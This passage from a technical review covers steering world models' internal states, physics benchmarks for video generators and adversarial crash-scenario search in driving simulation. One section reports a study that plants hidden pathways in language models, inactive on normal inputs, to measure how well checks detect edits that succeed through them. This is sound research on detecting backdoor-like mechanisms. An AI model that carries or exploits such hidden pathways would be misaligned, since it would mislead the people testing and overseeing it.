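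They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole state changes the output by 10 and copying one part changes it by 14, the rest must contribute −4, which the learned edit leaves out. Training DAS to match the effect of copying the whole state, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of the excess.

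A tester with an engineered simulator can use the same reference for braking. If copying the whole state from a run on packed snow into a run on dry asphalt lengthens the predicted stopping distance by 20 m, and a learned edit lengthens it by 30 m, the extra 10 m is not good evidence of anything the network has learned about snow. In the disc experiment, the researchers avoided encouraging such exaggeration by fitting the map to actual differences between states rather than rewarding larger effects.

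### Errors over a rollout

A world model feeds its predictions back into itself, so a small deviation may grow. If each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1, it will be 3.1 times as large after 12 steps and 117 times as large after 50 steps, which take five seconds at ten steps a second.

If each step multiplies the error by 0.9 instead, about half a percent of it is left after 50 steps, but the model may be erasing the requested change too. In the tailgating example, the gap could drift from 30 m back towards 48 m. A tester would find it hard to tell whether the model was undoing the edit or predicting normal driving, because real drivers who get too close also drop back. A useful control is a rollout from real or simulated footage of tailgating, where any drift comes from the model's ordinary predictions and not from an edit.

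### Checking the state and the later layers

Some models have a built-in measure of plausibility. In a recurrent state-space model, the learned prior gives the probability of the latent variable z for a given hidden state h. A tester can reject low-probability edits to z, but this also rejects many rare scenes. This check can also miss edits to h. Because the prior is conditioned on h, it changes with the edit, and the values of z sampled from it look normal.

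Measuring the distance from an edited state to real ones avoids that gap. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen (2026; not the Liu and Chen who steered the discs) tested how well such distances work. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test sentence but could become active after an edit. By switching the pathways off, the researchers could tell exactly which successful edits depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million edits on two tasks, choosing a pronoun and making a verb agree with its subject.

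The table gives the range of average AUC scores across models and tasks. The AUC is the chance that a check ranks a success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the "visible" cases, individual later units behave in ways they never do on the test sentences. In the "in-range" cases, every existing unit stays within its normal range and only their combination is unnatural.

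| Check | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest real state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Effect of the unusual part on other states | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Limiting later units to their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later layers to nearby natural states, then limiting ranges | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

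Many of the distance scores are below 0.5, which means edits with the wrong mechanism were often closer to real states than edits with the genuine one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the normal mechanism may need a larger edit. A tester who keeps only the edits closest to real data could therefore keep the wrong ones.

The best checks examine what happens after the edit. Liu and Chen hold each later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This check can miss states in which every unit is within its range but the combination is unusual, much as tailgating combines a common speed with a common gap that rarely occur together. It would also be hard to use for crashes, because it needs natural runs with the same outcome and recorded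 crashes are scarce.

Tests with planted pathways show what a check can detect, but not how often models have such pathways naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods relied on later units leaving their normal ranges. The main exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most important directions in the state. When only a few directions were excluded, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B depended on out-of-range activity. The low rate for standard edits is evidence only against pathways that push units out of range, because the same measure caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases that stayed in range.

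Optimisation was again a risk. When visible pathways were present, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. A tester could add a similar penalty when fitting a steering direction, but penalising all unusual activity will also discourage rare scenes.

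### False alarms, second opinions and physical laws

A conformal test turns any of these scores into a decision with a known false-alarm rate. The tester computes the score for, say, 999 real states and rejects an edited state if its score ranks among the most unusual 5%. If the edited state came from the same distribution as the real ones, the chance of rejecting it would be at most 5%. The test doesn't guarantee how many bad states it will catch, and it doesn't improve a poor scoring method. A test based on Mahalanobis distance would almost certainly reject a tailgating state whose Mahalanobis distance is 4.6.

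Disagreement between independently trained models is another warning sign. Each model needs its own steering directions, as in the disc experiment, so the tester could fit the same requested change separately in each one and compare the predicted stopping distances. A wide spread is a reason to distrust the predictions, but agreement may only mean that the models share a mistake. If they all learned from drivers who slow down near pedestrians, they may all predict that a car with failed brakes will slow down too.

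Oefinger and colleagues want a simulator to refuse to give a verdict when it has left its operating envelope. They list conformal tests and disagreement between models as possible ways to detect this. They describe disagreement as a heuristic, and say that reliable detectors that work across different kinds of robot do not yet exist.

A tester can also decode the edited state into frames, encode those frames again and compare the result with the edited state. In the example with p and q, the frames show a car at 15 m/s, so re-encoding them returns q to its old value and reveals the mismatch. Checking speed requires several frames. The check is least useful for friction, which may not show until the car brakes, so re-encoding earlier frames may lose the edit even when it is valid.

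Checking the finished video is the most direct way to find broken physics. A tester can track the car and check whether it speeds up without a force, passes through an obstacle or stops faster than any tyre allows. These checks also catch errors in unedited scenes. However, a prediction can be physically possible and still not match the requested friction, like the car that stops after 25 m on what should be packed snow. The tester must therefore also compare the prediction with the outcome that the requested friction implies.

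### Which deviations are harmless

A state can be far off the manifold without harming the prediction. If the next layer multiplies a state h by a matrix W, then adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 changes nothing, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues also describe cases where later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative, so changing it to an unusual value with the same sign has no effect.

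They propose a test that isolates the unusual part of an edit and checks whether it affects the output. The tester finds the real states nearest to the edited one, fits a flat surface through them, and projects the edited state onto it. The difference between the edited state and its projection is the unusual part, v. The tester then adds v to many other real states, which should include different roads, speeds and traffic because v may matter only in some of them. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, v counts as harmless. This check's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 (third row of the table), so a pass is useful evidence but not proof.

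If v does change the output, the tester still can't conclude that the edit is bad. *reward-lens* labels a flagged activation harmful when its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in the output. Steering edits are supposed to have large effects, so this rule would label nearly every flagged edit that successfully created a rare scene as harmful. The rule may still be a sensible warning for someone explaining how a network works.

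Replacing the edited state with its projection can be worse than leaving it alone. In the speed and gap example, the main trend runs along the line s = g, and projecting (2, 0) onto it gives (1, 1). This lowers the Mahalanobis distance from 4.6 to about 1.0, but the car now travels at 25 m/s with a gap of 40 m, which is no longer dangerous.

An edited state is best compared with the state the network produces when it encodes frames of the requested scene. For tailgating, the tester can render a car at 30 m/s with a 30 m gap in an engineered simulator, encode the frames and compare the resulting state with the edited one. If the two states are close and lead to similar rollouts, the edited state is unusual because the scene is rare. If they are far apart, the tester can remove the difference and rerun the model to check whether the rollout changes. Rendered frames may also produce unusual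 states in a network trained on camera images, so the tester should first measure how far rendering alone moves the state for an ordinary scene.

Grant and colleagues used this kind of comparison when fitting edits. They averaged natural states that already had the requested values and trained the edit to produce states near that average. In a small artificial task, this reduced the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting edits also worked better on data outside the training range. For friction, the average could be taken over states from simulated skids at a coefficient of 0.3, including frames from after the brakes lock.

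## Benchmarks of counterfactual physics in generated video

Researchers have run a cruder version of the disc experiment on large video generators. They change the prompt or the first frame instead of the internal state, generate a clip for each version, and check whether the two clips differ as they should. This requires no access to the network's activations, so it also works on commercial models such as Google's Veo 3.1, which outsiders can't steer.

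### Why one clip is not enough

Suppose a tester asks a generator for two clips of the braking car, one on dry asphalt and one on packed snow, and the car stops after 20 m in both. Few viewers would object to either clip alone, but comparing them shows that the snow had no effect on the stopping distance.

Scoring clips one at a time can also reward a model that never responds to changes in physical conditions. Suppose a sliding book knocks a can onto a shelf only above a certain speed. A model that leaves the can on the table at every speed is right about the slow book and wrong about the fast one, so it scores 50% on single clips and 0% on pairs. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same result for PhysRVG, a generator with extra training in physics. Its objects hardly moved, and it scored 50–52% on single outcomes and 0% on pairs.

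### Braking, friction and other variables

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 319 pairs of prompts written for real frames from the driving dataset nuScenes and the robot-arm dataset DROID. The prompts in a pair describe the same scene but differ in one physical variable, and neither reveals the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each generated clip separately, then the two together. It agreed with human judges 82% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

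The paired score averages four checks: whether the actions visibly differ, whether the motion diverges in a physically reasonable way, whether the background stays the same, and whether the outcomes differ in the right direction. Grok Imagine scored highest of the nine models at 51.7%, and the four open models averaged 28%. These scores overstate the models' ability, because a model that returned the same clip twice would pass the background check and score 25%. On the outcome check alone, Grok Imagine passed 45% of pairs and the average model passed 25%.

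| Variable changed | Driving example | Pairs | Average outcome score | Best model's outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of an action | Light or hard braking | 52 | 40.4% | 75.0% |
| Position of an action | Safe merge or sideswipe | 95 | 30.9% | 60.0% |
| Material or medium | Clear weather or rain | 30 | 23.9% | 66.7% |
| Obstacles | Clear road or traffic cone | 30 | 15.5% | 53.3% |
| Timing | Accelerating before or after another car | 82 | 15.3% | 25.6% |
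| Surface friction | Dry or icy road | 30 | 14.2% | 41.4% |

The results have no separate row for speed. The closest category is the strength of an action, but its average combines very different scores. One type of test in that group reached 75.4%, which must be acceleration, because only its number of clips can produce that percentage. Braking and robot pushes therefore scored about 27% combined, so the good result does not extend to the case that matters most in the braking example.

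Models scored lowest on friction. Only Grok Imagine passed more than 20% of the friction pairs, and Cosmos-Predict2 passed none. Only 15 of the 30 pairs involve roads, so the exact ranking means little. In one published example, the model draws the snow correctly, but the car brakes over the same distance as on the dry road.

Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond mainly to what is visible, and that friction is not visible in the first frame. This can't be the whole explanation, because where the real frame contradicted the prompt, the researchers edited it to show the condition, for instance by adding snow to a sunny road.

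Comparing paired clips reveals some faults that checks on individual clips miss, but most pairs failed at least one individual check. HunyuanVideo-1.5 passed the physics check on 64% of single clips but only 12% of pairs. Much of this kind of gap comes from clips in which the requested action never happened, which a separate check on each clip can catch. Across all the models, both clips passed every individual check in 314 pairs. Of these pairs, 13% failed the paired physics check and 8% failed the outcome check.

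The outcome check tests the direction of a change but not its size, so a car that should slide 22 m further on snow can pass if it slides just a few metres further.

### Asking for a friction coefficient

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how much generated videos respond to numbers in the prompt, such as friction coefficients of 0.28 and 0.40. They generated clips of colliding household objects, tracked the objects, and reran each scene in an engineered simulator with different values until the simulated motion matched the clip. The best-matching values are the clip's effective friction, speed or gravity. On correctly simulated videos, this method was off by 1.4% for friction and 1.1% for speed.

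Among ten generators, the lowest median error was 69% for friction and 54% for speed, even though the researchers kept only the 10% of results in each scene that determined the value most precisely. With a 69% error, a requested friction of 0.3 becomes 0.51 or 0.09. At 0.51, the car in the braking example stops after 23 m and the test records a pass.

The gravity measured in the clips barely correlated with the gravity in the prompt, with rank correlations between −0.13 and 0.16. In one MiniMax-H3 clip prompted with the Moon's gravity, objects fell as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², stronger than on Earth. These results make it doubtful that a tester could correct a consistent error by asking for a lower value.

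The same study includes 51 pairs of conditions on opposite sides of a change in outcome, like the two speeds of the book. When prompts described the expected outcome, nine of the ten models got both outcomes in a pair right less often than the 25% that coin tosses would achieve. The best model, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, scored 31% or 42%, depending on the style of prompt. When prompts left out the expected outcome, no model exceeded 12%.

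A correct outcome was also poor evidence of correct physics. In 929 of 2,385 gravity measurements, the outcome was right despite a large error. A tester who checks only whether the car hit the pedestrian could accept many such scenes, then get a wrong verdict when the pedestrian stands a few metres closer.

In the best version of one Wan model, fine-tuning on simulated clips with known parameters reduced friction error from 130% to 71% and speed error from 86% to 46%. On types of interaction left out of the training, speed errors fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%, though those scenes used objects and parameter ranges from the training. Another version of the model got slightly worse at the outcome pairs under one style of prompt.

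### Deleted, moved and heavier objects

In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 50 simulated chain reactions and 2,832 variants of them. Each variant deletes, moves or rescales one object, or changes its mass, and the simulator computes the new outcome. The first three changes appear in the starting image, but a change of mass appears only in the prompt.

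The researchers scored nine open models on 225 of these variants, including 75 that changed mass. One score measures the overlap between the places where motion should have started or stopped and the places where it did. Another measures whether motion that should have stayed the same did so. The first score was low for all four kinds of change, and the second was at most about 0.25–0.30 out of 1. Some pairs of clips were nearly identical when they should have differed, and others differed in the wrong places.

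Making a change visible therefore doesn't ensure that the generated video shows the right consequences. Invisible changes may still be harder to get right, since changes of mass had the lowest outcome score of the 18 types of test in *What-If World*, at 7.4%.

The chain reactions are so difficult that low scores don't show how well a generator responds to a change. Even in the original scenes, the overlap between generated and correct motion averaged 0.19, or 0.04 when the timing had to match. In 84% of 90 audited clips, the first error was that the scene did not stay consistent or an expected event never happened. Few of these generators would pass the preliminary check that Liu and Chen used for the discs, which tests whether the model can predict the changed scene from ordinary input.

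### Moving the camera

A reliable model should also produce the same physics when only the camera moves. In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) rendered objects that fall off an edge, collide or roll behind something, and varied the camera angle, the surroundings, the type of object and its appearance. Changing an object's appearance generally affected the quality of the generated clips least. Changing the camera angle considerably affected it in every model, although the underlying motion was the same.

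The measure compares clip quality, not trajectories, so a car could stop at different distances in clips from two camera angles without lowering the consistency score. Still, the result is a reason to test a steering edit from several angles before trusting it.

Most clips were unacceptable even without comparing versions. From a single frame, MiniMax-H3 produced an acceptable clip 36% of the time and Cosmos3-Super 19%. Giving Cosmos3-Super five frames, which show how fast the object is moving, raised its rate to 30%.

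### The spread of random outcomes

Averaging an edit's effect over many random seeds works only if the model produces different outcomes in roughly the right proportions. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine scenes with known odds, such as a die roll or a ball falling through rows of pegs. It gave six models the same starting image and prompt 32 times, changing only the seed.

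They measured the error with the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |p̂ᵢ − pᵢ|,

where p̂ᵢ is the share of clips with outcome i and pᵢ is its true probability. Veo 3.1 rolled the same number in every clip, which gives ½(5/6 + 5 × 1/6), or 0.83. It also sent a person at a T-junction the same way every time, whereas Cosmos3-Super and Runway Gen-4.5 split the turns almost evenly.

Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable clips, 28 differed significantly from the true odds. Most models produced too few different outcomes. The other 16 may also be wrong, because 32 clips are enough to detect only large errors.

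A model that concentrates on the usual outcome can miss rare dangers. If a pedestrian stumbles into the road in 5% of real encounters, 100 rollouts should contain about five stumbles. Such a model may produce none, and the tester would record 100 safe encounters. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that this could hide serious risks in tests of vehicles and robots. In the one model that let them adjust how strongly it follows its prompt, a weaker setting gave more varied outcomes but fewer usable clips.

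### Speeds and sizes outside the training range

The best-known evidence on extrapolation comes from Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated balls that rolled, collided or fell. Each model received the first three frames, which show how fast the balls are moving, and generated the rest.

Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, a large model's error in the speed of a rolling ball was 0.012, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range it was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A mid-sized model's error was 0.43 with 30,000 videos, 0.33 with 300,000 and 0.36 with 3 million. A larger model, with 456 million parameters, also did no better outside the range.

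When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on fast balls and then showed it a slow one, the ball in the generated video sped up towards the speeds in the training data. If the training data also included mirrored videos, the slow ball sometimes reversed direction. They conclude from these errors that the models copy the closest training example instead of applying a general law.

The models did much better within the range of their training data. For collisions, they handled missing combinations of speeds almost as well as familiar ones, provided that the training data surrounded the missing combinations. In a separate test with several kinds of object, increasing the number of training combinations from 6 to 60 cut the share of physically abnormal videos for unseen combinations from 67% to 10%. A tester is therefore more likely to get a physically plausible video from an unusual combination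 of familiar values, such as a high speed and a short gap, than from a friction coefficient lower than any in the recordings.

Later results mostly suggest that size alone does not solve the problem. Esmati and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Huberman and others that also found poor extrapolation in larger models. In the *CRONOS* tests, the 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 2.5 succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 23% for the 2-billion-parameter version, when both received five frames. That comparison concerns the quality of ordinary events, so it is only indirect evidence about extrapolation.

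Changing the training method looks more promising. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) rewarded a generator for motion that obeys Newton's laws, then tested it on higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and different friction than in training. The generator did better than an ordinarily fine-tuned model on every measure. This weakens the claim that video generators can't extrapolate at all, but a safety test needs much more accuracy than it takes to beat a poor baseline.

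### From changed inputs to edited states

A poor score in these tests can have two causes. A model may fail to turn the words "icy road" into an internal state that represents low friction, or it may have such a state but predict the wrong consequences. Steering could bypass the first problem. Kneifl and colleagues' probes read speed accurately from this kind of generator, and in two of their three models, steering reversed a rolling ball more often than prompting did. Steering in one place can't fix the second problem, because the model's ordinary dynamics still produce everything after the edit.

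The ball experiment separates these causes best, because the input showed the speed directly and the models did not have to interpret a prompt. An edit that reproduced a model's internal state for an unfamiliar speed would produce the same wrong future. A different edit might do better, but the tester would be relying on a state that the model doesn't normally produce for that speed. *Apple-π* (2026) found a related weakness in current video models, which have trouble using the position and velocity at the end of one physical process as the starting point for another.

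Most of the evidence on friction comes from prompting, so it places a weaker limit on what steering could achieve. Generators rarely produce the correct sliding motion through their ordinary controls, but their internal dynamics might still be able to produce it.

These benchmarks also omit world models built specifically for driving, such as Vista. Even a good score would not show whether tests run in a model give the same results as tests on real vehicles.

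General video models are changing quickly. *What-If World*, from May 2026, reports scores for Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0 but not for Cosmos 3 or MiniMax-H3, which appear in *PhysResponse* in November. In *PhysResponse*, Cosmos3-Nano had a speed error of 54%, compared with 82% for the older Cosmos-Predict2, but both had a friction error of 77%.

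## Scenario search in driving simulation

In an engineered simulator, the tester sets friction directly as a number. For the car that brakes for a pedestrian 30 m ahead, combining eleven speeds from 10 to 20 m/s with eight friction coefficients from 0.1 to 0.8 gives 88 runs. By the formula for braking distance, the car hits the pedestrian in 38 of them. The runs also show which speeds are safe at each friction coefficient. At 0.3, for example, the car stops in time from 13 m/s but not from 14 m/s.

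Testing every combination of parameter values becomes impractical once a scene has more than a few parameters. Ten parameters with ten values each would require 10 billion runs. Testers therefore start from dangerous scenes that really happened or search for new ones.

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in the place of one of the drivers. In the 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had started the crash, no crash happened. In the 39 where it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the rest, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. Such a test includes only scenes that a human driver got wrong, so it misses situations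 that people handle well and the software does not.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) searches for new scenes by training simulated drivers to make dangerous moves around the car under test. Nothing dangerous can happen in most moments of driving, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They also corrected for the simulated drivers misbehaving more often than real ones, which let them estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. They tested a real car on a track among simulated traffic, and the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing would have. Several of the same researchers later built TeraSim (2025), a simulator that generates traffic to uncover unsafe events nobody had thought of testing.

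### Why search a learned model

One reason to work with a learned state, even when friction is already a simulator parameter, is that learned scenes look realistic. A driving policy that takes camera images may react differently to a rendered street than to a real one.

The other reason is that a model trained on recorded traffic can pick up drivers' habits without anyone describing them. Programmers can write a rule that makes simulated drivers stop at red lights, but it is much harder to write down how a driver hesitates at a junction, starts to go, and then stops again because a cyclist has appeared.

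Neither reason applies strongly to friction, because the physics of a sliding tyre is comparatively well understood and an engineered simulator can already compute it. A sensible approach would be to learn traffic and appearance from data and model the tyres with equations.

### How STRIVE makes traffic collide

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, the clearest early case of search in a learned latent space. STRIVE changes only the behaviour of the traffic in a recorded scene, until some vehicle collides with the car controlled by a given planner. The planner is the part of a driving system that predicts what others will do and chooses the car's path. It receives the exact positions of the surrounding traffic, so the test uses no camera images.

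The traffic model is a conditional variational autoencoder trained on the nuScenes driving data. It takes two seconds of motion and a map as input. For each vehicle, it outputs a normal distribution over 32 latent numbers, which represent what that driver might do next. A decoder turns a sample from these distributions into six seconds of traffic. At each step, it accounts for how the vehicles affect each other and outputs a forward and an angular acceleration for each one. A kinematic bicycle model, a few hand-written equations that treat a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel, converts these into a new position and heading.

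To create a collision, STRIVE leaves the first two seconds alone and adjusts the latent numbers of all the other vehicles to make this sum small:

L = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢₜ ‖yᵢₜ − ŷₜ‖².

Here yᵢₜ is the position of vehicle i at time t, and ŷₜ is the position of the planner's car. The weights δᵢₜ add up to 1 and are largest for the vehicle and moment closest to a collision. The search therefore selects the attacking vehicle automatically, and can switch to another vehicle if it gets closer.

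The search follows gradients, but a planner may be an ordinary program that has none. STRIVE therefore gives the planner latent numbers too, and adjusts them to make the decoder's path for the planner match the path the real planner takes. With a rule-based planner, the two paths differed by 1.23 m at the end of the search.

Another term in the objective penalises latent values that the traffic model considers unlikely:

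−(1/N) Σᵢ γᵢ log p(zᵢ),

where N is the number of vehicles and p(zᵢ) is the model's probability density for the latent numbers of vehicle i. This is the plausibility check, and it ran into trouble straight away. The nuScenes data contain no collisions, and with a strong penalty the researchers found it difficult to make any vehicle hit the planner. They therefore relaxed it for the likely attacker. The weight on the penalty is close to 1 for vehicles far from a collision but can fall to 0.005 for the one about to cause it.

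The learned prior thus keeps the bystanders realistic but barely constrains the car that matters most. For that car, STRIVE relies on the bicycle model, which turns even improbable latent values into a path a car could follow.

STRIVE uses a kinematic bicycle model, which assumes that the tyres don't slip, so it can't represent a skid. A tester could add friction where the decoder's output enters the model's equations, for instance by capping each car's total acceleration at 2.9 m/s² for a coefficient of 0.3. The cars would then take a realistic amount of time to stop on snow. But the simulated drivers would still follow each other as closely as on a dry road, because the traffic model has no input for the road surface.

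### What the search found

Rempe and colleagues started from 1,200 recorded sequences and used a rough filter to select those likely to produce a useful collision, which left fewer than 500. They ran STRIVE against two planners. The first replayed the path of the recording car and collided in 43.7% of STRIVE's scenes. The second, a rule-based planner that reacts to traffic and replans five times a second, collided in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes before the search.

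The STRIVE paper also compares its method with a simpler one that chooses one attacker in advance and adjusts its accelerations directly, without a traffic model. The comparison covers the replay planner and only the scenes where both methods caused a collision.

| | Direct search | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's average acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attacker leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
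| Distance to the most similar recorded path | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Improbability under STRIVE's traffic model | 963 | 323 |
| Collisions with a known escape | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The second-to-last row favours STRIVE because STRIVE's search is designed to lower that number. The other rows have less of this bias or none, and they also show that the learned model makes the attacker drive more normally.

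The researchers then used the scenes to improve the rule-based planner. With its original settings, the planner collided in 68.6% of held-out attack scenes and 4.6% of ordinary ones. Tuning one set of parameters on both kinds of scene cut the collision rate to 51.4% in attack scenes but raised it to 6.0% in ordinary ones, because it made the planner drive too aggressively there. The researchers then added a second set of parameters for dangerous moments and trained a small network to decide when to switch. With this change, the planner collided in 54.3% of attack scenes and 4.6% of ordinary ones.

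Most of the remaining head-on collisions happened under every setting the researchers tried. The planner could not change lanes, and tuning could not fix that. They already knew about this limitation, but it is a good sign that the search also found it.

### Was there a way out?

For each collision, STRIVE runs a second search for a path that lets the planner's car avoid all the other vehicles and is still likely under the traffic model. The search keeps the other vehicles close to their paths in the attack scene. It has to adjust their latent variables too, because the decoder lets every car react to the others, so changing one car's path would otherwise shift the rest. If the search fails, STRIVE discards the scene. The search succeeded for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's collisions and 82.4% of the replay planner's.

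At these rates, 1,200 recordings gave fewer than 120 avoidable collisions for the rule-based planner. Collisions from behind had the highest share without an escape, probably because the car in front often can't do much when the driver behind fails to brake.

An escape route found by the second search is limited evidence that a scenario is fair, because the search has access to everyone's future movements. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s on dry asphalt. A driver who takes a second to react needs more than 31 m to stop, so the collision is unavoidable. But the search can make the car brake before the pedestrian moves, so it would count the collision as avoidable. A fairer check would base the escaping driver's actions only on past events and include a reaction delay.

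The check must also use the physics of the scene. If the tester has lowered friction to 0.3, an escape that requires braking at 6 m/s² is physically impossible. A failed search doesn't prove that no escape exists, because the search follows gradients and can get stuck in a local optimum.

*Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent to edit a scene step by step. The agent can add a vehicle, change or replace a path, or block part of the road. Danger is measured by how many safe plans the car under test has left, out of a fixed set that includes going straight and changing lanes to the left or right. The agent earns a higher reward for leaving fewer safe plans, but a penalty for leaving none discourages it from creating unsolvable scenes.

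This measure can separate situations where a crash is avoidable but only narrowly from those where it is unavoidable, which the distance between two cars can't. It can also account for the difficulty added by a vehicle blocking the next lane, even if that vehicle never comes close. Its weakness is that the set of plans is fixed and may omit a swerve that would have avoided the crash.

### Starting from the collision

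Searches like STRIVE depend on the recorded scene having a suitable attacker nearby. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, avoid this by inserting a new vehicle at the moment of impact and working out how it got there. Their method, COSTER, has three stages:

1. **Choose the moment.** A model trained on Waymo's public driving data predicts which speeds are likely on each stretch of road around the target car. COSTER picks the time when these predictions are most spread out, as measured by their entropy, H = −Σ p log p. If all the traffic is sure to move at one speed, H is zero. It is high where some vehicles may be waiting and others moving fast.
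2. **Place the vehicle.** COSTER finds the spot next to the target where another vehicle is most likely to be, gives it a likely heading, speed and size, and slides it across until the two touch.
3. **Run time backwards.** A variational autoencoder trained on ordinary traffic reconstructs the path that led there, taking account of the surrounding vehicles at each step. COSTER then replaces each movement with the closest one from a stock of feasible movements.

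By inserting a vehicle, COSTER produced a collision scene from 74.1% of the recordings, compared with about 9% for CAT and SEAL, which alter existing vehicles. COSTER builds a collision into every scene it produces, but the collision is only certain if the target vehicle keeps to its recorded path. A driving system that brakes earlier than the recorded vehicle did may never meet the inserted vehicle.

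Like STRIVE, COSTER uses a model of normal driving to produce something abnormal. An older backwards method, Adv-BMT, places the colliding vehicle at random, and its vehicles crossed the road boundary in 62.3% of scenes, compared with 10.2% for COSTER. When Kim and Choi combined random placement with COSTER's backwards model, the rate was still 51.8%. With COSTER's placement and Adv-BMT's model, it was 19.4%. Most of the crossings therefore came from starting the model in a state that ordinary traffic doesn't produce. This is the off-manifold problem again, with a vehicle's position and speed in place of a network's activations.

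Kim and Choi also trained driving agents on 1,000 scenes from each method and tested them in simulation on difficult Waymo recordings. Agents trained only on unaltered recordings collided in 32% of these scenes, while agents trained with COSTER collided in 22%, which is the 31% reduction the paper reports. The 22% rate came from training on five versions of each scene, and with one version the rate was 24%. Training on Adv-BMT's scenes raised the rate to 38%, so training on implausible crashes may make agents drive less safely.

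The agent still crashes in more than a fifth of difficult scenes. This makes it far less capable than a commercial driving system, and its improvement may not carry over to one. The paper also does not report a search for an escape route, so some of the crashes may have been unavoidable.

The choice of moment also has a limitation. Kim and Choi acknowledge that the method may miss dangerous scenes where speeds are predictable. An example would be a line of cars moving steadily over black ice.

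### Steering generated video towards failure

STRIVE adjusts 32 numbers per vehicle and does not generate images. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches a far larger space, the starting noise of a video world model. In Vista, the driving model it uses, this noise consists of 921,600 numbers. With the initial frames and the car's planned path fixed, the noise alone determines which future the model generates.

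The tester describes the unwanted outcome in words, such as "a collision occurs". A vision-language model watches the generated clip and answers whether this happened, and the search tries to raise

log p(yes) − log p(no).

After each clip, StressDream adjusts the noise in the direction that should raise this score. Computing that direction exactly would require working backward through 50 rounds of noise removal. StressDream instead calculates how the finished clip would have to change to raise the score, then applies a scaled version of that change to the noise. On a robot model small enough to try both methods, the shortcut raised the score and the exact calculation did not, possibly because of rounding errors.

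A second set of terms keeps the noise close to typical random noise. Random noise with 921,600 independent numbers almost always has a length within two or three units of 960, the square root of that count, so StressDream pulls the noise back whenever its length leaves that range. It also penalises regular patterns across the image and correlations between the numbers. Like distance measures for edited activations, these terms compare the noise only with what the model was trained on, so they can't be used to check whether the resulting crash obeys physics.

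Seo and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with known dynamics. A car moves at constant speed near a circular danger zone, and its steering command is sometimes reversed. The paper gives the chance of a reversal as 0.2 per step, but *Naughty Dubins Car*, a page on the project's website, gives 0.4. Of 5,000 command sequences, 2,147 could lead into the danger zone. The search found a failure for 88.8% of these and correctly found none for 92.8% of the others, so about nine in ten of the sequences it flagged could actually fail.

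Without the plausibility terms, the search raised many more false alarms and predicted worse outcomes than the true dynamics allow. With ordinary sampling, by contrast, even the worst of ten random rollouts often missed a failure that could happen.

The driving results are less clear-cut. The standard version of Vista could not produce a collision even when steered towards one. In one example, the other vehicle vanished. This fits the earlier finding that Vista often generates collision-free futures when started from the moments before real crashes. The search produced collisions only after the researchers trained Vista further on data that included dashcam footage of crashes. They take this as a sign that StressDream finds only outcomes that are possible under the model. Any gap in the training data therefore also limits what a tester can find, much as it did with STRIVE.

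On driving scenes, steering produced clips that matched the requested event better than random sampling did with the same number of clips. But the scores came from other AI models, which judged whether each clip fit its description and looked sound. The paper's main result, that the share of failures detected rose from 54% to 94%, must come from its robot-arm tasks, where people judged the outcomes and the researchers knew which actions had actually failed.

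The search also predicted failures for some robot actions that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that these may have been risky actions that succeeded by luck, and many of them did look risky. That is plausible, but distinguishing lucky successes from false alarms would require repeated trials of the same action.

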